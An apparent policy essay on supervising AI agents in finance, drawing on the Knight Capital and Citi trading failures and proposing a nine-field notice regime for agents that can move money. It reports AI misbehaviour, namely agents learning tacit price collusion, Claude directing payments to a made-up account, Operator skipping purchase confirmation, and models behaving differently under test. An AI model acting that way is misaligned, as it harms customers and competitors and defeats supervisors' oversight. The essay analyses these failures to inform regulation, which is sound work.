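On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million on unwanted trades. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American securities regulator, the trouble began with a routine update to Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight wrote new code so that the router could take part in a programme for small investors' orders that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start.

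The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. If anything had turned the function on after that, it would have kept trading after an order was complete. For the 2012 update, Knight reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

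When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked properly. On the eighth, the switch started Power Peg, which kept sending orders after customers' orders were complete. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. While looking for the cause, its staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

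A notice about the update would have described the new code, which worked. The danger came from code that Knight thought it had removed. But a supervisor could have found out that nothing would stop the router if it went wrong. Knight had no automatic control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and none that halted trading when the firm exceeded its capital limits. One account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but it was not linked to any automatic control. Knight relied on staff watching a screen that did not show the limits and lagged on busy days.

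A general request for documents might not have revealed this, because an official would have had to notice what Knight's papers left out. The rule that Knight broke already required brokers to keep a written description of their controls. Knight's description was incomplete for about a year. It left out, among other things, a trading desk that had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 after using test data for live prices. Compliance staff had mostly checked that existing controls worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the yearly certificate, sincerely believing that the controls complied with the rule. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, which was the first under the rule (SEC 2013).

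### A basket worth $444 billion

The Nordic flash crash of 2 May 2022 started in London, at a securities firm owned by Citigroup. A trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the dollar value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The screen would normally have displayed the true value, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), but a price feed was unavailable and the software used a price of minus one instead. The trader saw "-58,000,000", which looked like the intended value.

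Citi's controls then stopped most of the basket, but not all of it.

| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| Basket as entered | $444 billion |
| Left after hard blocks, which a trader cannot override | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm, which spread orders over the day | $189 billion |
| Suspended by the algorithm's own controls | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

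A pop-up box had listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only 18 without scrolling and could override all the soft ones with one click, which the trader did. The algorithm sold shares for about 14 minutes, until the trader noticed an odd figure in another system and cancelled the order. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes. The fall briefly wiped out €300 billion of market value, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Citi fined £62mil after UK trader triggered 2022 flash crash* (2024), citing Bloomberg. Citi lost $48 million on the trades, and two British regulators later fined it £61.6 million in total.

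The main missing safeguard was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citi's New York desk had had one since 2013, and the FCA concluded that a similar block in London would have cancelled the whole order. A single question on a form about the largest basket the system would accept could have exposed the gap, because the London desk would have had to answer that there was no limit.

A notice would have been less reliable on another control, which suspended orders in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citi raised the percentage from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and did not review it until after the crash. If Citi had filed a notice in 2019, the supervisor would have had the wrong figure for the two years after that change.

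Hard blocks would work just as well on an AI agent, since they stop any order that is too large, whatever the reason. Soft warnings might be less useful, because an agent with the authority to override them could dismiss all 711 faster than the trader did.

In this case the supervisor already knew a good deal. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms, had criticised Citi's controls repeatedly since 2018. In August 2020 it wrote to firms about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades and asked them to assess themselves. Citi's reply in March 2021 admitted weaknesses on all 11 of the issues raised and listed 59 fixes, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). In January 2022, three months before the crash, the PRA again told Citi that it was concerned about preventive controls. Citi added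 the missing block 11 days after the crash, which suggests that it was not very hard to build.

This case casts doubt on whether a notice will prevent accidents. This one happened even though officials had asked broadly the right question and received a fairly candid answer, and the firm was working through a long list of repairs. Requiring the firm to set a maximum basket size by a certain date, or making some similarly narrow demand, might have achieved more than another round of feedback.

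The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticised Citi for testing its systems one at a time instead of following an order through all of them. A year before the crash, Citi's engineers had switched off a check that duplicated another, and a software bug switched off several other checks. The system then sent more than a million orders in a single stock, at about 600 per second.

The bank with the cash agent could make the same mistake. Suppose its tests show that the agent correctly asks to move £2,000 and that the payment system correctly carries out the instructions it receives. If the agent states amounts in pence and the payment system reads them as pounds, both tests pass but the customer's transfer becomes £200,000. A supervisor that saw both results would have no reason to worry unless it asked whether anyone had tested the two systems together.

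### What AI agents have got wrong so far

The known losses from AI agents are much smaller. In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde accidentally gave cryptocurrency worth $441,000 to a stranger who had asked for about $320, according to OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents.

Nik Pash, the agent's developer, explained what went wrong in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which he published under the name pashpashpash. The agent bought about $300 worth of a token to send to a stranger, then checked its balance after the purchase instead of before. Its wallet already held 52 million of the tokens, a gift from their creator. The agent had no memory of the gift and sent everything. SolanaFloor reported that it had lost that memory in a crash, which happened because the name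 of one of its software tools was too long. The stranger quickly sold the tokens for only about $40,000, so the size of the loss depends on how one values them.

A supervisor who asked how much this agent could pay out without approval would have learned that it could pay out the entire wallet. A $500 cap would have prevented almost all of the loss. Restarting the agent and asking it what it owned might also have revealed the memory problem. Nobody reading a description of the agent would have predicted that a long name would cause a crash.

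A safeguard described in a notice can also fail in use. OpenAI designed its Operator agent to ask users to confirm purchases. In February 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery, without asking him to confirm. A supervisor reading a notice before launch would have seen the confirmation step listed and probably found it reassuring.

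Other losses build up too slowly for a spending cap to catch. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to staff who asked for them, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. The shop's funds fell from about $1,000 to under $800, but no single sale would have alarmed a supervisor.

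No regulated firm ran any of these agents for its customers, so a duty on such firms to notify supervisors would not have covered them. These cases are also a poor guide to how often agents fail, because a bank whose agent misdirects a payment can usually refund the customer without making the error public.

### Agents that learn not to compete

An agent may also do harm while doing what its owner asked. Suppose two firms each tell an agent to earn as much profit as possible over the long run. If both agents find that undercutting a rival starts a price war, they may keep prices high even though the firms have never spoken. Each firm's file would contain only a sensible business instruction, without the emails that people who fix prices often leave behind.

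In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested whether AI agents would collude on prices. Two agents sold similar products and set prices for 300 rounds. Each could see past prices, its own sales and its own notes, but could not send messages to the other. The researchers compared the agents' prices with the competitive price, at which neither seller can earn more by changing its price alone, and with the higher price that a monopolist would charge for both products.

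The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. They charged more when their instructions told them not to undermine profitability than when the instructions reminded them that a lower price usually means more sales. An official could read either set of instructions without suspecting that it would lead to high prices. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they kept prices up partly to avoid a price war.

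Dou, Goldstein and Ji found something similar in trading. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), they simulated a market where several algorithms had private information about an asset's value. The algorithms used reinforcement learning, which means they tried different trades and repeated the profitable ones. If one of them traded aggressively on its information, the price moved and everyone's profit shrank, so they could earn more as a group by holding back. The algorithms learned to hold back without communicating.

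This happened in two ways. When prices contained little random noise, an algorithm could tell that a rival had traded aggressively and respond by doing the same, which made restraint more profitable. When prices were noisy, aggressive trades often lost money through bad luck, and the algorithms gave up on them too soon. Because they all learned the same way, they all became too cautious. In both cases the market became less efficient. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes newer research by Dou and Goldstein in which AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices have been rising.

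These markets were much simpler than real ones, and the main pricing experiments used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. It would be a mistake to read the results as a forecast. (Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, still took the possibility seriously enough to warn in November 2026 that trading agents could collude, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.)

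The experiments suggest a useful test. Before launch, a firm could have two copies of its agent compete and check whether prices stay above the competitive level. It could not test its agent against a competitor's, which it doesn't have, but a supervisor with notices from both firms could at least ask them to take part in a joint test.

### Would agents all sell at once?

Central banks worry more about herding, in which many agents make the same trade at the same time. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November 2026 that agents could speed up bank runs and warned of the risk of traders relying on a few models trained on overlapping data. Suppose a rumour spreads that a bank is in trouble. Moving one customer's £5,000 elsewhere is prudent. But if 300,000 such customers have agents that run on the same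 model and read the same rumour, £1.5 billion could leave in minutes. The bank's notices to supervisors would not mention these agents, because the customers brought them.

According to Bruce's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee judged in April 2026 that firms were not yet using agents in ways that threatened the whole financial system, but that this risk could rise rapidly. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the committee examined what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information or interact.

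Agents built on ten different models would still sell as a herd if their owners had all told them to cut risk after a 5% fall. In October 1987, programs far simpler than a language model helped turn a decline into a crash by selling automatically as prices dropped. Gong (2026) argues in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* that the effect on the financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how agent designs are spread across institutions and connected to one another. The paper offers a framework rather than proof, but its argument fits the 1987 case. To detect herding risk, a supervisor would need to know about firms' selling rules as well as their model suppliers.

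In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues had language models trade with one another in an adapted version of a classic experiment. When people take part, they often produce a bubble followed by a crash, even though they know the asset's true value. In some of the markets every trader was a copy of the same model, while in others different models competed. The models mostly kept prices close to the true value, and their strategies varied less than people's do. That looks like an improvement on human traders in a calm market. But if the models all misread the same piece of news, fewer traders would have a different view and buy what the others were selling. The experiment cannot show how likely that is, since nobody knows an asset's true value in real markets.

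The most relevant study, BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), is still under way. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, launched it in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project puts language-model agents in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to see how the agents interpret information, move money and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. They also plan to examine how the agents behave under stress and explore ways of influencing them, according to a project poster. Breeden said such work could explore whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, such as keeping markets stable.

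The project appeared to have published no results by early December 2026. Any future results could help supervisors decide which details of an agent to collect. For example, if agents on the same model trade alike only when they also have similar instructions, supervisors who relied on a list of model suppliers would overestimate the danger. Because the agents manage portfolios, the results may have little bearing on trading that takes place in fractions of a second.

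### Where each kind of failure becomes visible

The table sorts these failures by where a supervisor could first see them.

| Where a supervisor could see it | Failure | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one firm's file | No limit on total size | Citi's London desk | The largest order the system will accept |
| In one firm's file | Nothing stops the system automatically | Knight's order router | A test that deliberately exceeds the firm's limits |
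| In one firm's file | No cap on payments | Lobstar Wilde | The most the agent can pay without approval |
| Only across firms | Same model, signals or selling rule | Agents that withdraw deposits on the same rumour | Comparable answers from many firms |
| Only across firms | Agents learn to keep prices high | The pricing and trading experiments | A joint test of rival firms' agents |
| Only in live use | Drift | An agent whose orders grow by 1% a day | Comparing its behaviour with the version the firm tested |
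| Only in live use | Unexpected reactions to people or other agents | Claude's shop | Records of what the agent actually did |

A supervisor doesn't have to predict a mistake such as Knight's missed server if it can make sure that safeguards will limit the damage. Good tests would also let the firm document some of the dangers of live use before launch. A bank can simulate late salaries, restarts and customers who lie about a relative's illness. But some models behave differently in tests than in real use, so a supervisor should treat good test results in a notice as weaker evidence than an equally good record with real customers.

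Interactions between systems are the hardest to test, because each system may look harmless alone. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers on Amazon offering a textbook about flies for millions of dollars. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's, perhaps because the second seller did not own the book and would have had to buy a copy to fill an order. Each round raised prices by about 27%, so ten rounds multiplied them by nearly 11. The more expensive copy reached $23.7 million before someone stepped in.

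Anyone who had seen both rules could have predicted this by multiplying two numbers. Two language-model agents have no such numbers, so a supervisor could only find out how they would respond to each other by running them together many times in a simulation or watching them in the market.

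## What should trigger a notice, and what should it contain?

A firm should have to notify its supervisor when software in a regulated activity could do more than a set amount before a person must step in. For an agent that handles a bank's cash, the measure would be the most money it could move in a day, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. The firm can answer nine questions in about two pages, and provide test reports and logs only if the supervisor asks for them. Nobody has published this exact rule. It is an inference from the rules for trading, mergers, outsourcing and medical devices, and from researchers' proposals for identifying AI agents.

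### Four possible triggers

The technology a system uses is the simplest trigger for a notice, but it is a poor guide to risk. If firms had to give notice of any system that uses a language model, the duty would cover one that summarises meetings and cannot move any money, but not ordinary software like that with which Knight Capital lost over $460 million. Firms could also avoid the duty without reducing the risk, by having a language model write a trading program overnight and running only the program by day. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) defines a financial agent by its "capacity to initiate or materially shape an economic transaction", rather than by its autonomy or use of a language model. Under this definition, a simple script that controls a wallet may count as a financial agent, while a highly autonomous customer-service bot may not.

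A trigger based on the regulated activity is the least vague, because the law already defines payments, lending, dealing in securities and prescribing. It also determines which supervisor gets the notice. But banks have used software to make payments for decades, so this trigger alone would cover everything from the cash agent to the program that pays standing orders. A narrower list of activities can leave out too much. The EU's list of high-risk uses, for example, includes credit scoring but not moving people's savings.

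Autonomy is closer to what worries supervisors, but researchers measure it in different ways. The five human roles in the Mills review match the levels in Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), where the user is a "consultant" at level 3. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy scales, includes one where the AI is the consultant, at level 2. One product can also span several levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that a product's ordinary chat might be at level 1 while its research mode reached levels 3 to 5.

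An autonomy trigger is also easy to avoid. Suppose the bank has a clerk approve the cash agent's 20,000 transfers an hour. The clerk has 0.18 seconds for each one, but on paper the agent now acts only with a person's approval. Feng and his co-authors suggest certificates based on their autonomy levels, which might help if the issuer observed how the clerk reviews transfers.

Under the fourth trigger, the firm works out the most its agent can do before a person must step in. For payments, this is the total the agent could move in a day. For trading, it is the largest orders and positions that automatic limits allow. For lending, it is the total credit the agent could approve. For prescribing, it would be the number of patients and the riskiest drug on the agent's list. Only limits that the agent cannot change should count. An agent without limits should count as able to move everything it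 can reach, as Lobstar Wilde did with its wallet. A person should count as stepping in only if they have enough time and information to refuse.

The table tests the four triggers on six systems.

| System | Uses a language model | Regulated activity | Highly autonomous | Can do a lot before a person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that suggests code to programmers | Yes | No | No | No |
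| Model that drafts advice for a financial adviser to check | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The cash agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The cash agent with the hurried clerk | Yes | Yes | Not on paper | Yes |
| Knight's order router | No | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| Program that pays standing orders | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The fourth trigger gives the most sensible answers, except that it also covers software that processes standing orders. A fault in that software could misdirect a lot of money, but it only follows customers' fixed instructions. The rule could exclude it by covering only software that chooses whether to act, when, with whom or for how much. MiFID II already defines algorithmic trading in much this way. The trigger would cover software that carries out a regulated activity, makes at least one of those choices, and could exceed a set amount before a person steps in.

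The threshold's main advantage is that firms would mostly have to limit the damage an agent can do to stay below it. A bank could do this by lowering the agent's limits. But it might also split one large agent into ten small ones, so the rule should treat agents that do the same task for the same firm as a single agent.

Money is an imperfect measure of harm, however. Sending £5,000 to a fraudster is much worse than moving it to the customer's own savings account, so payments to other people need a lower threshold. Small losses of interest spread over many customers might never reach a daily threshold. The supervisor would need a call-in power for such cases, with its grounds written down in advance.

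Firms can already rate their agents with Liu, Saxena and Asthana's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which scores 12 dimensions, including how many people an agent could harm and whether its actions are reversible. One high score puts an agent in the top tier, and full authority to execute transactions gets a high score. The cash agent would therefore be in the top tier whether its limit was £5,000 or £5. That is reasonable for a bank choosing its own controls, but a supervisor with limited staff needs to distinguish between those two agents.

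### What researchers would register

Most published proposals cover how to tell the other party in a purchase or payment who operates an agent, rather than how to notify a supervisor. The supervisor already knows who operates a bank's agent, but it can still borrow ideas from these proposals.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers attached to an agent's actions, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. An identifier could lead to an "agent card" that lists the agent's goal, tools and permissions, how many people it can directly affect, and how easily a person can oversee it. If people complained that an agent was running financial scams, a regulator could match the identifier on a transaction to the card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. The paper does not call for immediate adoption, partly because collecting so much information threatens privacy.

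Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) surveys these tools and a proposal for identifiers comparable to business registrations. Kolt is cautious about monitoring because watching a fast agent is expensive and finding a problem does not prevent it. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving every running copy of a system its own identifier, as each Boeing 747 has. The paper finds the case strongest where AI could have a large impact, for example by making financial transactions. If the bank ran a separate copy of the cash agent for each of 200,000 customers, it would need 200,000 identifiers but only one notice.

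*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) goes further and proposes an "Autonomy Under Law Architecture". A register would link each agent to a legally responsible person and to documents that set out its authority. Software would check each action against those documents before the agent took it, and would block the action or refer it to a person if it exceeded that authority. Courts, regulators and other firms could look up who is responsible for the agent, but the details would stay with the parties to the transaction.

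If the cash agent tried to move £6,000 when its limit was £5,000, this system would stop the transfer, but so would an ordinary hard limit in the bank's own software. The paper also still lists testing in practice among its open questions. The bank's limit lacks only an outside record of what it was supposed to be, and a notice can provide that record much more cheaply than this system.

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes registration in three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration, as Blycha and colleagues summarise it, also records the agent's function, responsible deployer, permission to use data and level of autonomy. In return, the deployer receives legal protections. Full registration also requires the deployer to post a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims, and to adopt a contract for settling disputes. Courts, insurers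 and the agent's trading partners would use the records. Werbach expects the resulting insurance market to sustain the system without a government mandate.

One of Werbach's incentives is limited liability. This would be a mistake for banks, which should not be able to reduce their responsibility for their systems by filling in a form. Delaware Secretary of State Patibanda-Sanchez and a co-author (2026) propose to "wrap AI in legal form", which raises the same concern.

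An open register of AI agents can fill with entries that don't work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a register that runs on three blockchains and that anyone may join. It gained more than 170,000 entries in under four months. Only 3%, 4% and 15% of the entries on the three blockchains had a valid file and at least one working service, or roughly 12,000 agents in total. On one blockchain, 446 batch transactions created nearly half of the entries. Most of the agents' reviewers appeared to be coordinated fake accounts. Licensed firms that face penalties for false filings should do better, but a supervisor would still have to remove entries for agents that no longer run.

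Identifiers could help most with agents that customers bring themselves, since the bank cannot file notices for those. Estonia's government backed official "AI ID codes" in June 2026, according to its *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* quotes the prime minister as saying it must be clear "who is acting on whose behalf with what rights". *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a register where a bank could check an agent's credentials and trace its owner, as it checks a company today. A proposal published by AI Frontiers would protect privacy by letting a neutral third party hold such details and disclose them only through legal process after an agent caused harm.

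Banks cannot yet count on recognising their customers' agents. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, six looked to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser, and only one signed its requests so that websites could verify their source. In the United States, the proposed AI AGENT Act would have a federal standards agency identify technical standards for authenticating agents, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

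### Nine fields for the first filing

Supervisors should include a field in a notice only if it helps catch a known kind of failure and gives them something to do about it.

| Field | Failure it helps catch | What the supervisor can do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible person | Everyone assumes that someone else can stop the agent | Call that person, and hold them to account |
| Task | The firm puts the agent to a new use without review | Compare its transactions with the stated task |
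| Permissions and limits | No limit on total size, as at Citi's London desk | Ask for a lower limit before launch |
| Model and supplier | Many firms share one faulty model | Find and warn every firm that uses it |
| Data sources | A missing feed, planted instructions, or many agents reacting to one signal | Ask what the agent does when a source is wrong |
| Tests and results | Two systems work alone but not together | Ask for the missing test or a smaller launch |
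| Monitoring | Harm continues because nobody is watching the right number | Ask for an earlier alert, or for the figures |
| Kill switch | Staff cannot stop the agent, or make things worse by trying | Request or order a stop, knowing what will follow |
| Planned changes | The notice goes out of date | Agree now on tests for later versions |

Much of this list comes from earlier papers. The agent card in *Visibility into AI Agents* covers the task, permissions, developers, tools and human oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) found that India's sector regulators all require a named officer, continuous monitoring and independent testing, although none yet mentions AI agents inside regulated firms. Those three fields would therefore apply familiar duties to a new kind of system. Three other fields are inferred from the Citi and Knight cases and from medical change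 plans: the total an agent can move, what happens after a stop, and how the firm will test later versions.

The notice should describe the agent's task precisely enough to show when a transaction falls outside it. "Moves money only between a customer's own two accounts" would exclude a payment to a stranger, while "helps customers manage their money" would cover almost anything. The notice should also give the exact model version, because nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. If a developer found a fault in one version of Claude, a list of every bank using any version of Claude would be too long to help much. The bank should also name the developer when it rents the model through another company.

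Firms may struggle to fill in the notice's fields on tests and kill switches from what their suppliers publish. For 25 of the 30 agents in the index, developers disclosed no results of internal safety tests, and only four agents had safety documents about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. Developers described a way to pause or stop 20 agents. Four others that could act on their own had no documented way to stop them, and some business platforms could only stop all their agents at once. The index relied mostly on public information from 2025, and a bank can demand more in a contract. The bank should still run its own tests, because the supplier does not know which accounts the bank will connect to the agent.

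The first filing should contain only these nine answers, each a name, a number or a few sentences. When it files, the firm should have ready the full test reports, the agent's written instructions, the supplier's contract, the logs and the record of changes, and it should send them within a few days if the supervisor asks. Some firms will already have part of this because, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out, the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them and keep logs.

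This division is an inference from two opposite mistakes. European notices of algorithmic trading contain too little information for a supervisor to decide which firm to question, while the American merger form that a court struck down required every filer to provide details that officials needed from only a few. The EU may be moving towards shorter filings too. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) advised providers to expect reform to keep the duty to register high-risk systems but require less information.

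### A cash agent that could move £1 billion a day

Suppose the bank plans to launch its cash agent for 200,000 customers, with a limit of £5,000 per customer per day. If the agent made the same mistake with every customer, and they all had enough money, it could move £1 billion in a day. Here is an invented example of the notice the bank might file.

| Field | The bank's answer |
|---|---|
| Responsible person | The head of retail savings, who can be reached at any hour and can stop the agent |
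| Task | Moves spare money between a customer's current and savings accounts at this bank, leaving enough for the next 14 days' bills |
| Permissions and limits | Cannot pay anyone else, lend, or change its limits. £5,000 per customer per day, in both directions together. No limit across customers, so £1 billion a day |
| Model and supplier | A named developer's model, version of 14 September, rented through a named cloud company |
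| Data sources | Two years of the customer's transactions, scheduled payments, and the customer's messages to the agent |
| Tests and results | Simulated a year on 50,000 past accounts. Left too little for a bill in 0.3% of account-months, against a pass mark of 0.5%. Most moved in a day, scaled up to 200,000 customers: £60 million |
| Monitoring | A report each morning, with an alert if more than 1% of customers missed a payment the day before |
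| Kill switch | Operations staff can stop all transfers within five minutes. Completed transfers stand |
| Planned changes | About six model updates a year, and overdraft offers next spring |

An official who knew nothing about language models could find several problems here. The agent can move nearly 17 times as much as it needed on the busiest simulated day, because the bank set no limit across customers. The test result is better than the pass mark, but 0.3% of 200,000 customers is 600 people a month who may miss a bill. If the bank replies that most of them would have missed it without the agent, the supervisor should ask for figures comparing missed bills with and without the agent.

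The kill switch may also be too slow. If the bank's payment system can make 1,000 transfers a second, the agent could make a transfer for every customer in 200 seconds, well before staff could stop it or read the morning report. If staff stopped the agent the day before rent was due, customers' rent money might be stuck in savings. The supervisor should ask whether the bank has a simple program ready to move it back.

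Suppose the supervisor requires a notice above £50 million a day, and both a notice and a ten-day standstill above £500 million. These thresholds are also invented, and there is no evidence yet on where they should be set. The bank could choose among several limits.

| Limits | Most the agent could move in a day | What the bank must do | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 each | £1 billion | File and wait ten days | None |
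| £500 each | £100 million | File, then start at once | Bringing back £1,200 for rent takes three days |
| £50 each | £10 million | Nothing yet | The agent is almost useless |
| £5,000 each and £100 million in total | £100 million | File, then start at once | None, even on the busiest simulated day |
| £5,000 each, for the first 2,000 customers | £10 million | Nothing yet | Everyone else waits |

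The total limit of £100 million is clearly better than the £500 limit per customer. Both cut the worst case by 90%, but the £500 limit could itself cause people to miss their rent. This is a good reason to ask firms for both limits, since a supervisor that saw only the limit per customer would probably ask the bank to lower it.

A £100 million limit would still allow the agent to take £500 from each of the 200,000 customers. If that money was for rent, the limit would not protect any of them. The bank could also require the agent to pause after moving money for 20,000 customers in an hour, until someone has checked a sample. A fault would then reach a tenth of the customers before anyone checked.

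Starting with 2,000 customers would let the bank launch without filing. That seems acceptable, because the bank would learn how the agent behaves while the agent could do only limited damage, and the bank would have to file before going above 10,000 customers. But the supervisor would not know about the small launch. If it wanted a full list of the banks using each model, it could ask firms to add small agents to a yearly register, giving just a name, a task and a model version for each.

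### When the firm must file again

A notice should describe the agent currently running, but firms should not have to file a new one for every change. Liu and colleagues advise firms to reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or setting change. The rules below are inferred from that advice, the trading rules on material changes and the change plans for medical devices.

| Change to the cash agent | What the bank should do |
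|---|---|
| Lower limits, or a small repair that does not affect its decisions | Keep a record |
| A new version of the same model | Run the tests agreed in the notice, then send the supervisor the version number and results |
| Growth to 300,000 customers | Go ahead if the notice planned for it and the £100 million total still applies |
| Higher limits | File a new notice |
| A different developer's model | File a new notice |
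| Power to pay other people, offer overdrafts or start other agents | File a new notice |

Suppose the supplier releases a new version and the bank runs it on the same 50,000 past accounts. If the new version leaves too little money for a bill in 0.4% of account-months, it passes, and the bank can use it the same week. If the figure is 0.6%, the bank must either keep the old version or file a new notice explaining why the change is worth making. The pass mark stays at 0.5% however many updates there are. If the bank instead allowed each version to be slightly worse than the last, six updates could together do a lot of harm without any of them failing.

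The bank also needs a plan in case the supplier withdraws the old version before the new one has passed. It could switch customers to the simple program that moves money back and leave the rest of the service off until it has a model that passes.

A supplier may also change a model without announcing it. For military systems, Blycha and colleagues propose a register that would record whether a model's state is fixed. An unauthorised update would be grounds for withdrawing the system's authority. A bank could take the less drastic step of running the same 1,000 test accounts through the agent every night. A language model's answers vary a little between runs, so the bank would first have to measure the normal range. If the answers moved outside that range, the bank would treat the model as a new version and run the full tests.

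To detect slow drift, the bank needs to compare the agent's behaviour with that of the version it tested, as a firm would for a trading agent whose orders keep growing. Suppose the cash agent leaves an average of £400 in each current account at launch, and the amount grows by 2% a month. If the bank agrees to investigate any difference from launch above 20%, the growth will trigger an investigation in the tenth month, when the average reaches about £488. At 4% interest, the extra £88 costs each customer only about £3.50 a year, so few would complain.

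The customers may have changed rather than the agent. People spend more in December, so a good agent would leave more in their accounts then. The bank can check by rerunning the agent on the original test accounts. If it leaves more in those accounts than it did the first time, its behaviour has changed, and the bank should correct it or file a new notice.

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, argue that neither a single test before launch nor periodic reviews are enough for systems like these. They propose software that runs alongside each model and enforces limits within milliseconds, and regulator-run agents that look for dangerous patterns across firms. The nightly test is a much cheaper step in the same direction, but it would not detect several banks' agents reacting to one another.

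Finally, a notice should lapse after a year unless the responsible person confirms that its figures are still right, and the bank should close the notice when it switches off the agent. Otherwise the supervisor's list would fill up with abandoned projects.

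## Could supervisors act on the notices, and would they be worth the cost?

Supervisors could respond to most notices about AI agents with powers they already have, but many have too few staff who can assess one. Notices are easiest to justify for agents that could do a lot of damage, because a notice costs about the same to file and read whether the agent could lose £2 million or £200 million.

### What the FCA could do with a notice

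Suppose the FCA receives the notice for the cash agent, which could move £1 billion a day because the bank set no combined limit across customers. British law gives the FCA four main ways to respond.

| Response | What the FCA might do about the cash agent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | Require the bank to explain why it has no total limit | Someone must know what to ask |
| Require a test | Make the bank pay an independent expert to test the agent and the payment system together | The report may take months |
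| Limit or halt | Restrict the agent to 10,000 customers, or stop it | The FCA needs legal grounds, and the bank can appeal |
| Warn other firms | Tell other banks about a fault in the same model | The warning must not expose one bank's secrets |

The FCA can ask for information or order an expert's report without showing that anything has gone wrong. It needs a reason, such as protecting consumers, to limit or halt an agent, but it can make an urgent restriction take effect at once. The FCA could therefore introduce a duty to notify without asking Parliament for a new power to stop agents.

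The FCA used a similar power in June 2020 against the British arm of Wirecard, a German payments company that had just admitted €1.9 billion was missing. The order was meant to protect customers' money, but people whose payment apps relied on Wirecard could not spend their balances for several days. Halting the cash agent could similarly leave customers unable to access their rent money.

Notices would probably improve warnings the most. The FCA now mainly publishes general lessons. In September 2026, for example, it summarised what several firms had said about AI models with hacking skills but added no rules (A&O Shearman, *UK FCA findings on frontier AI and cyber resilience*, 2026). With notices, the FCA could identify and phone every bank using a faulty version of a model.

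Officials who are unsure what to ask can get some help from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a body of securities regulators. In May 2026 it published a non-binding toolkit that covers agents as well as older kinds of AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). The toolkit includes sample questions for examining firms' use of AI and indicators for monitoring it, according to A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit*.

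### Who would read the notices?

The number of officials needed depends mostly on what triggers a notice. The trade publication CIO Dive reported that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents. Of those firms, 93% gave their agents autonomy, which is about 58% of all financial firms. In the Bank of England's survey, only 2% had agents that act with little human involvement.

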